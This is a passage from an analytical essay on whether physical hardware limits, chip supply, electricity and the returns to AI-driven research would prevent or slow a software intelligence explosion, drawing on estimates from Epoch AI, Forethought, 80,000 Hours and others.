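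The largest claims come from simulations. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such devices use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy, but its own demonstrations all ran in software. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates a more than ten-million-fold advantage for one simple task. Whitelam (2026), in *The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer*, simulated a device that came within 40% of the thermodynamic limit of efficiency. It was about as capable as a simple multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest kinds of neural network.

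Hardware results are more modest than they look. *First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine whose units take a continuous range of values instead of just 0 and 1. It factored 4,891 into 67 and 73 about 33,000 times as fast as software using a standard formulation of the problem. The new formulation accounted for a factor of 3,000, measured by running both formulations on the same ordinary processor. The special hardware added a factor of 11, and only 1.22 in another mode of operation. The machine also used digitally generated random numbers, because the team has yet to connect a physical source of noise.

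The American company Extropic has gone furthest towards language models. Its *Z1T* (2026) introduces transformer-like models for the Z1 chip and claims over 100 times the energy efficiency of GPUs, though this is the company's own figure. The design leaves some of the work to conventional processors, so the total saving could be much smaller. If the work that used nine-tenths of the energy moves to a chip that is 100 times as efficient, total energy use falls only about ninefold. Z1 also has to average many random samples to produce an ordinary number, and halving the error takes four times as many samples.

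Public and private funders are taking the approach seriously. Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. Its competitor Normal Computing (2026) raised $50 million after completing the design of a physics-based chip in August 2025. Thermodynamic chips could be a successor to better transistors if Extropic's figure holds for large models, but the evidence so far does not show this.

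### Reversible circuits

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which erases nothing, could in principle go below it. The more immediate benefit is that a reversible circuit can recover the electrical energy that ordinary chips lose with every switch. That energy is far greater than the Landauer minimum.

A reversible circuit recovers energy by charging its wires gradually and then returning the charge to the power supply. *RENESIS* (2026), which introduces software for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that the charge has no path back unless the circuit undoes the calculation that put it there. Undoing the calculation takes extra wires and steps, and *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) predicts that converted chips will need more area. Charging more slowly wastes less energy, but according to *RENESIS*,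 cutting the waste to a tenth also cuts the speed to roughly a tenth.

At present prices, running reversible chips slowly to save electricity isn't worthwhile. An H100 costs $30,000 and uses $3,000 of electricity over five years. Ten chips at a tenth of the speed would do the same work with $300 of electricity, but they would cost $300,000. Slowing down saves money only when electricity costs more than the hardware, so reversible computing needs much cheaper chips more urgently than better physics.

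Cannell adds that reversible circuits accumulate errors because, unlike ordinary circuits, they do not erase noise at every step. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, who researches reversible computing, estimates that it had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. Given so little funding, slow progress is weak evidence that reversible computing cannot work, but it does suggest that a commercial system is far off.

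### Cannell's argument from the brain

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* gives the most detailed argument that hardware leaves little room for an intelligence explosion. If the brain is already close to the practical limit of efficiency, he reasons, hardware that matches it will have used up most of the possible gains, and progress afterwards will be slower. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than physics allows, AI systems that matched it could still improve their hardware a millionfold.

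Cannell treats each signal through a synapse, the connection between two neurons, as an analog multiplication with up to 8 bits of precision, which needs about 100,000 charge carriers and roughly 10^-15 joules. The brain performs perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 of these operations per second, so the synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's wiring needs a similar amount. Cannell puts the brain's actual power at 10 watts (the usual figure is 20), which is 5 to 50 times the combined minimum. He also estimates that the GPUs of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limit.

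DaemonicSigil objects that nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. A digital circuit could multiply two 8-bit numbers by erasing at most 16 bits, using about 5 × 10^-20 joules, some 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, and conceded that he should say so more consistently. His figure is well supported for those computers. Ho and colleagues used a different method to derive a limit for CMOS, which implies about 8.5 × 10^-16 joules for an 8-bit operation, almost the same as Cannell's estimate.

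The brain may be much further from the limit than Cannell thinks. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argues that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because neurons pump thousands of ions in and out to send each signal. Cannell answers that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies by it and updates it, and that the many particles provide the precision. This answer works only if a synapse does all this each time a signal arrives, and it does not cover the long fibres that just pass signals on. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert likewise says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to move a single bit and is probably very far from the theoretical limit.

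The limit for wires is also in dispute. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a signal on a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so wires use up to a million times more energy than necessary. Tiny voltage converters or mechanical switches could in principle allow wires to run at lower voltages, but Byrnes doubts that manufacturers will achieve this soon.

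Even if Cannell's estimates are right, hardware could still become at least ten times as efficient after it matched the brain, not counting long-distance wiring, because a conventional machine at Ho and colleagues' limit would do the brain's arithmetic on 0.1 to 1 watt. The argument also assumes that AI needs brain-like efficiency before it can improve itself. A reader of *Brain Efficiency* objected that AI first needs algorithms as capable as the brain's, which could run on inefficient hardware.

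A data centre can use less energy-efficient hardware than the brain, which evolution had to fit inside a skull, cool with blood and run on food. In the discussion of the $250 prize, Byrnes pointed out that an AI system with a thousand times the brain's power consumption would still cost less in electricity than the minimum wage, since 20 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour is $2 an hour. Cannell answered that the whole world's energy would then support only 250 million such systems. That would limit the number of AI systems, but it is still far more researchers than humanity has ever had. Cannell's own estimate for GPUs is lower, at about 1 kilowatt per human-level system when many run together, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run a million of them.

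Cannell expects AI to make transformative progress by the middle of the century, not to stop near the human level, and argues mainly against an explosion that takes hours or days. That argument relies more on the supply of GPUs than on the brain. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million suitable GPUs in the world, enough for about 10^26 FLOP a day, and estimated that training a human-level system would take between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. If each further step needs ten times as much, a week on every GPU in the world would provide slightly too little compute for one step at the upper estimate, but enough for about three at the lower one. This limit loosens as manufacturers add chips, even if the new chips are no more efficient.

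## More chips instead of better chips

About half of the recent growth in the largest AI computers came from adding chips, and half from improving them. Adding chips does not require smaller transistors, so it can continue as long as companies can get the money, factories, memory and electricity. The third premise of the sceptical argument, that total compute stalls once chips stop improving, is therefore probably wrong for the next few years. It becomes more plausible after about 2030, when the chip industry may no longer be able to expand fast enough.

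### Where the growth came from

The compute of a training run is the number of chips times their peak speed, utilisation and running time, so the growth rates of these four factors multiply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated the first two rates from data on about 500 systems. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, but it includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

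If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 9,500-fold in ten years. If chips stopped improving but companies kept adding them at the same rate, compute would still grow about 110-fold in that time. It would double every 18 months instead of every nine, and a 9,500-fold increase would take almost 20 years.

The compute used in the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, faster than the computers themselves. The performance of companies' own systems, measured at their fastest number format, grew 3.0-fold a year, and training runs became 1.4 times as long each year (3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2). Pilz and colleagues assume a constant utilisation of 40%, so it doesn't contribute to the growth. Running time can't keep growing at this rate, because the longest runs would last 16 months by 2030, and a developer would then do better to start later with better chips and methods. If chips stopped improving,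 developers would have less reason to wait, so somewhat longer runs would make sense.

Higher spending accounts for more of the growth than the increase in the number of chips does. The hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year, faster than the number of chips, because each chip became more expensive. Speed per dollar therefore rose only about 1.3-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

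xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will be 100 times as fast, with two million chips, a cost of $200 billion and a power requirement of 9 gigawatts. A system of the same speed built from Colossus's chips would need 20 million of them, $700 billion and 30 gigawatts. An end to better chips would thus make the 2030 system about three and a half times as expensive.

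### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after the companies' first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. AI data centres are the main reason for the increase, though not all of the money goes to AI.

Ten times as much would be more than $7 trillion a year. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that focuses on risks from AI, puts $10 trillion at just under a tenth of world economic output, so $7 trillion is about 7%. If chip prices stayed the same, a tenfold increase in spending would let the number of chips grow 1.6-fold a year for about five years. A second tenfold increase is impossible unless the world economy grows enormously.

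Whether companies can afford even the first increase depends on revenue from AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI developers now have annual revenue of about $100 billion, and that it has more than tripled every year since 2022. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion around 2030. But revenue that high would require AI systems that can do most of the work people do on computers. Investors are therefore paying for the next generation of data centres partly because they expect AI to keep improving, and a few disappointing years could end the growth in spending well before anyone runs out of money.

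Total compute would keep growing for a while after spending stopped growing, because new chips would still add to the old ones. Suppose chip purchases have doubled every year and each chip lasts five years. The number of chips in use is then 1.94 times the latest year's purchases (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16). If purchases stay constant from then on, the number in use rises over four years to five times a year's purchases, which is 2.6 times as many as before, and then levels off.

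### Factories and memory

Chip factories are harder to expand than budgets. TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for phones. Production of AI chips could grow much faster than chip production overall because AI chips took over this capacity. According to 80,000 Hours, AI chips now use about half of it, which leaves room for one more doubling. After that, the supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new factories.

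New factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML makes. In July 2026 ASML promised to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and by another 30% in 2028. *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026) reports that customers had already booked nearly all of its extreme ultraviolet capacity through 2027. By October ASML was saying it could not fully meet demand in either year, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). It has started a large expansion in Eindhoven, but the first phase will not be complete until 2029. Until then, ASML plans to get more out of its existing capacity by upgrading customers' existing machines and selling new versions that process more wafers.

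80,000 Hours warns that even if ASML makes as many machines as it can, world chip production may grow only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also became 30% more efficient every year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold recently. The 20% figure is informed opinion, based on remarks by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and a forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed AI scenarios. It can be consistent with ASML's promise of 30% increases in its yearly output, because chip production depends on all the machines in use, whose number can grow more slowly.

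The table compares ten years of growth under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and better chips, as in 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | 9,500× |
| More chips at the same pace, none better | 1.6× | 18 months | 110× |
| 20% more chips a year, each 30% better | 1.56× | 19 months | 85× |
| 20% more chips a year, none better | 1.2× | 3.8 years | 6× |

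The first two rows describe the leading supercomputers and the last two describe the world's supply. A single company can grow its computing power faster than the world's supply for a few years by buying a larger share of the chips, but not for a decade. The last row is closest to the stall that sceptics predict, and it requires both a shortage of factories and an end to better chips.

Memory is already scarce. SK Hynix and Micron, two of the three main manufacturers, have said the shortage will last until 2028 or even 2030, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*. Memory makers also compete with TSMC for lithography machines. They accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter, when ASML sold 17 extreme ultraviolet machines for about €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter,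 vows to expand capacity* (2026).

Part of the shortage exists because chipmakers choose not to expand faster. They have been through several cycles of boom and bust, and a factory that opens just as demand falls can lose billions. Elon Musk complained that the maximum rate at which memory and processor makers are comfortable expanding "is much less than we would like". He is planning his own factory in Texas, called Terafab, but it will need ASML's machines too.

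Higher prices could persuade the chipmakers to build more factories. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion in the past five years, 80,000 Hours notes, while the four technology companies planned to invest almost five times as much in 2026 alone. These companies could easily pay TSMC to build more, or guarantee its sales for years ahead. Customers have already begun asking ASML about orders for 2029 and 2030. But money cannot shorten the time it takes to build a factory and its machines, unless AI and robots learn to build them faster. The shortage of factories is therefore more likely to slow growth around 2030 than to hold it at 20% a year for decades.

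### Electricity

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to become the main constraint. The leading system would need 9 gigawatts in 2030, which equals the output of nine nuclear reactors and is more than any industrial site uses. So far, construction has stayed ahead of the trend. Their extrapolation gave about 600 megawatts for the leading system in June 2026, and by September Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating data centre, Colossus 2, had reached 946 megawatts.

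Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, each with its own power supply. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. No single site then has to supply 9 gigawatts, but the power still has to be generated. 80,000 Hours calculates that at the current level of chip sales, AI will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would need 40% or more. The United States has expanded its electricity supply that quickly before, but regulation and a lack of skilled workers could delay another expansion.

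The price of electricity is a minor obstacle. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs a tenth as much as the chip, so tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 18%. AI companies can therefore outbid most other users and pay for sources of power that would be too expensive for a steelworks.

But no power system can support a doubling every year for long. SPIE's *Lithography and AI and quantum computing* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that within a decade or so AI training would need more power than the world has available. He added that this would not happen, because better models and algorithms would reduce the need. Forethought estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. If that amount doubled every year, AI would match the whole world's 2025 electricity use between 2033 and 2035, which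 is consistent with Fouquet's date.

The physical limit is much further away. Forethought suggests that AI's share of electricity could rise about 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together these would support 300,000 times as many chips. If the number of chips grew 1.6-fold a year, that increase would take about 27 years. Collecting all the Sun's energy in space would allow a further billion-fold increase.

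Only the 100-fold increase in AI's share matters much for the next decade or two. A 3,000-fold increase in solar energy would require capturing most of the sunlight that reaches the ground, and Forethought deliberately ignores human obstacles such as regulation and competing uses of land. Still, the estimate rules out the version of the third premise in which physics stops total compute from growing once transistors stop shrinking.

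### Dividing one training run among many chips

More chips are useful only if they can share the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a job can gain from extra processors:

speedup = 1 ÷ (serial share + parallel share ÷ number of processors)

The serial share of a job is the part that has to happen in sequence. If that share is 5%, ten processors finish the job 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 processors finish it 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 processors finish it 19.6 times as fast. No number of processors can finish it more than 20 times as fast.

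Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. AI developers usually use extra chips to train a larger model on more text in the same time, which increases the parallel part of the work. But training also contains two sequences of steps that no one has found a way to run in parallel. The training program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text, and it can't start the next batch until it has done so. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before it.

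Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run can become under these conditions. The first difficulty is moving data. When N groups of GPUs share a batch, each with its own copy of the model, they have to combine their results afterwards. For each weight, every group receives this many numbers:

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N

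Each group of GPUs receives one number per model parameter when there are two groups, 1.8 when there are ten and almost two when there are a thousand. The amount of data per group therefore levels off as developers add groups, while each group's share of the calculation keeps shrinking. At some point the GPUs spend more time exchanging results than calculating. Larger batches would give them more to calculate between exchanges, but beyond a certain batch size a model learns little from the extra text.

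Developers can also split the matrices within a layer, give different layers to different GPUs, or give each GPU some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Each method adds communication between GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that utilisation on H100s with ordinary connections starts to fall when a run exceeds about 10^28 FLOP. Special high-bandwidth connections raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP.

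The second difficulty is delay. Even a tiny message takes time to travel between chips, and a training run cannot take less time than this:

minimum time = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Adding chips does not reduce any of these three numbers. At about 10^31 FLOP, the minimum time exceeds three months, and the run becomes impossible no matter how low a utilisation the developer accepts.

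If training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, the largest runs will pass 10^28 FLOP in about 2027 and reach 10^31 in about 2032. Efficiency falls gradually beyond the first threshold, so developers could go past it at a higher cost. Better connections might raise the limits by up to a factor of 100, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. To go further, researchers would have to make larger batches useful or design models with fewer, wider layers, which may be difficult.

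These limits come from a theoretical model of one training method, which developers have already begun to supplement. 80,000 Hours says that most training compute now goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Separate groups of chips can work on separate attempts without exchanging data until they finish. The 10^28 threshold therefore probably affects reinforcement learning less, although the weight updates still have to happen in sequence.

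### Running many AI researchers at once

AI systems that do research are much easier to spread across many chips than a single training run is. Each copy of the model can work on its own group of chips and share its findings as text. When a company trains a model with 70 billion weights, each group of GPUs receives about 140 billion numbers after every batch, while a detailed research report is a few thousand words. Twice as many chips can therefore run twice as many AI researchers, even if the chips are in different countries.

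OpenAI claims to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, and said its models produced more than 100 billion tokens in the process. 80,000 Hours equates this with about a thousand years of human thought. A single copy writing 140 tokens per second, the limit calculated earlier for a medium-sized model on one chip, would have needed more than 22 years, so OpenAI must have run many copies at once.

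Doubling the number of researchers does not necessarily double progress, because Amdahl's law applies to research too. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a software engineer who spends half the day writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the engineer's total output rises only 1.8-fold, because planning and coordination take as long as before. In AI research, the slow parts include long experiments and decisions that depend on their results. Even so, research involves many questions that people can investigate independently, which is why companies employ thousands of researchers. A limit on the size of one training run would not prevent AI systems from working on thousands of smaller improvements.

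### Whether growth slows before AI can do the research

The constraints on factories and electricity start to matter at about the same time. 80,000 Hours expects fast growth in compute to continue until at least 2028 and then slow, with the critical period between 2028 and 2032. It estimates that if compute then grew 50% a year, AI would take three to five years to make the progress it now makes in two. If the number of human researchers also stopped growing quickly, it would take five to seven years.

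*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate. Becker works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, mainly by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while the compute developers used also grew exponentially.

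Whitfill and colleagues explain both trends with a simple model. A system's time horizon depends on its effective compute, so more training compute and better algorithms both lengthen it. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and these need compute too. If developers always divide their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, a slowdown in compute reduces both sources of progress equally:

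growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon doubles every 14 months. If compute grows by 50% a year, which 80,000 Hours considers possible, the time horizon doubles every two years.

In the model, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members have similar algorithms but different amounts of training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and test, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The gains levelled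 off slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. It predicts that AI systems will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

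This is good evidence that a slowdown in compute would matter, but the model excludes recursive self-improvement by assumption. In the main calculation, compute alone limits how fast algorithms improve, so a million AI researchers would contribute nothing without more chips for experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to the model and get the same result if growth in labour slows along with growth in compute. Growth in human labour may slow in this way because companies pay for researchers and chips with the same money, but growth in AI labour need not, since AI researchers could become more capable on the same chips.

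Progress since 2024 also fits the model poorly. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that time horizons began to grow faster in 2024 and 2025 without faster growth in compute, and concludes that developers can find new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that improve AI at little extra cost. 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. But reinforcement learning grew from a tiny share of training compute to more than half, which can happen only once. Its compute can now grow only as fast as the total, so the faster trend may not last.

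If the trend does last, AI systems will reach month-long tasks before compute growth slows. In September 2026 the best models completed three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is almost six doublings longer. Models would get there in the second half of 2028 at four months per doubling, or in early 2030 at seven months, about when the shortages are likely to become serious. A METR researcher's post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, advises against extending the trend much beyond one working month, because AI systems would by then be doing a significant part of AI research and progress would probably accelerate.

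Forecasts of automated research mostly fall in the same few years. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI Futures Project expects an "automated coder" between about 2027 and 2030, and AI that is better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target is weaker evidence than an independent forecast because OpenAI needs to attract investors and staff.

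*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives much later dates. It reports a survey of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could take over most AI research long before it could match the best lawyers, therapists and diplomats. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

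If AI systems learn to do AI research by 2030, compute will still be growing quickly, and a later slowdown cannot prevent self-improvement from starting. The end of better chips matters much more if they take until 2047. If compute grew 50% a year from 2030, it would increase about a thousandfold by then. With 20% more chips each year and no improvement in each chip, it would increase only 22-fold.

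## Self-improvement on fixed hardware

If the supply of compute stopped growing, AI systems could still search for better algorithms, and each improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that this software loop would stall. That depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, and the estimates are too uncertain to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down. Even a loop that slows down could begin with a year or so of very fast progress.

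### When software progress accelerates

The standard model has one main parameter. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems do with a given amount of compute. Then:

A = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

The exponent r, known as the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative research has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

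Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research they do each month is proportional to their software efficiency, because doubling that efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

- To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
- Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
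- Meanwhile the AI researchers have become twice as productive.
- Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

This factor is below 1, and progress accelerates, only if r is greater than 1.

| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Ten doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
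| 1.2 | 1.78× | 0.89× | 6.3 |
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 10 |
| 0.8 | 2.38× | 1.19× | 24.6 |

If the first doubling takes a month, the first ten take about six months when r is 1.2 and two years when r is 0.8. The next ten take two months at 1.2 and more than eleven years at 0.8.

An r of 1.2 is close to the earlier example in which each doubling took nine-tenths as long as the one before. The example in which each doubling took half as long would require an infinite r.

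This model already includes Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first, and cites drug development, in which a billion dollars of research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He adds that the difficulty lies in the problem, so AI researchers would face it too, and that even a slow decline in productivity adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. The objection succeeds only if difficulty grows faster than the workforce. When r is 1.2, all of his claims hold and the eleventh doubling needs about 320 times as much research as the first, but by then the chips can run about a thousand times as many researchers.

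An r below 1 would not make the loop harmless. In Eth and Davidson (2025), *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress becomes slow. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly how fast the best AI systems improve now, including the gains from growing hardware. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

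### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has measured r for AI systems that do research, so the estimates are based on data about human researchers. If the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is about 2. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8–2.4) |
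| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning from trial and error with less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It comes from dividing the median improvement in algorithms on large problems, 28% a year, by the roughly 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Image recognition has the best data, but it is a much narrower task than the ones language models perform.

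Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the figure for image recognition and adjusts it in five steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, unadjusted | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
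| Compute for experiments no longer grows | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines on which to find new algorithms | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Researchers will have used up easier improvements by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The fraction 9/16 is the ratio of two measured doubling times for efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found 16 months.

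The outcome depends largely on the first adjustment, which treats doubling training efficiency as equivalent to quadrupling the number of AI researchers. This adjustment is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of how much human productivity rises with ability. Without it, the other four steps give an r of about 0.6, and progress slows from the start. Forethought also estimates r at 1 to 2 for gains in running efficiency alone, but does not lower that estimate to account for fixed hardware.

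The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that r is above 1. Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts a closely related quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort (counting compute as well as people) both roughly tripled each year. All three estimates are close to the dividing line, and none is accurate enough to show which side AI research falls on.

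### A simulation with compute held constant

Forethought put its estimates into a simulation that begins when AI systems take over all research at an AI company. It assumed that 30 copies of an AI system replace each human researcher, and that each copy is as capable as that researcher but thinks 30 times as fast. It also assumed that the company's compute never grows and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

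The 900-fold increase in labour speeds up software progress much less than 900-fold, because researchers duplicate each other's work and experiments still need compute. From surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model, Forethought estimates an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. For the same reasons, each later doubling of software efficiency changes the pace less than in the basic model:

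time for each doubling = time for the previous one × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The parameter p measures how much additional AI researchers speed up research. The median estimate is 0.3, so twice as many researchers make research only 23% faster. When r is 1.2, each doubling is therefore about 3% shorter than the one before it, instead of 11%. A low p also makes the slowdown more gradual when r is below 1.

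The simulation also limits how far software can improve, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. In the median case, progress therefore accelerates only for the first 70-fold gain in training efficiency.

Forethought ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from its ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace took place within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. Allowing time to train each new generation of AI barely changed these results. The share of runs with at least ten years of progress in one year rose to 32% in a version where AI speeds up research gradually over five years, probably because that version used a higher r and a more distant ceiling.

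The first result depends more on the initial speed-up than on acceleration. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so software alone must advance six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. The chance of drawing an initial speed-up above six is about 60%, almost the same as the headline result. If automation only doubled the pace of software research and r were 1, AI would keep improving at its recent rate.

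That still counts against the fourth premise, which predicts a stall. But a burst of fast, steady progress is not an intelligence explosion, and making ten years of progress in one year requires both a favourable r and a distant ceiling. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in its exact numbers.

### How far software could improve

Forethought's separate note on physical limits puts the ceiling about 12 orders of magnitude above the software of a future research-capable model. The estimate compares AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, which fits the earlier estimate of up to 10^15 operations per second, since thirty years is about 10^9 seconds. Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 FLOP, extrapolating from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If each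 of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, training would have five orders of magnitude to gain before it matched the efficiency of human learning.

The rest of the estimate comes from ways in which software could learn more efficiently than people do.

| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| More data for each connection in the network | 10–100,000× |
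| No time spent on irrelevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the strengths of different people | 3–10× |
| Better learning algorithms | 3–30× |
| Better coordination between copies | 3–10× |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowered the upper end to 10 because some may overlap. Adding the five orders of magnitude from GPT-6 gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

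Five orders of magnitude is too high for the models covered by the latest public figures. The largest published estimate as of September 2025 was Epoch AI's 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4. That is 500 times the human figure, or 2.7 orders of magnitude, which lowers the midpoint to just under 10. On the trend described earlier, the largest runs will reach 10^29 FLOP in about 2029. If compute stalls soon, the lower figure is the right one, because companies will never train a model that large and so won't have its inefficiency to remove.

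The largest item in the table is also the least certain. Under an influential rule for language models, training should use about 20 tokens for each adjustable number in the model. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but, by Forethought's count, takes in only one piece of data per second, or 10^9 in thirty years, so by that standard it is severely undertrained. However, a second of sight and sound contains far more information than one token, and nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

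Measured progress covers only a small part of the claimed range. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms reduced the compute needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text by a factor of about 700, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, 12 orders of magnitude would take about thirty years.

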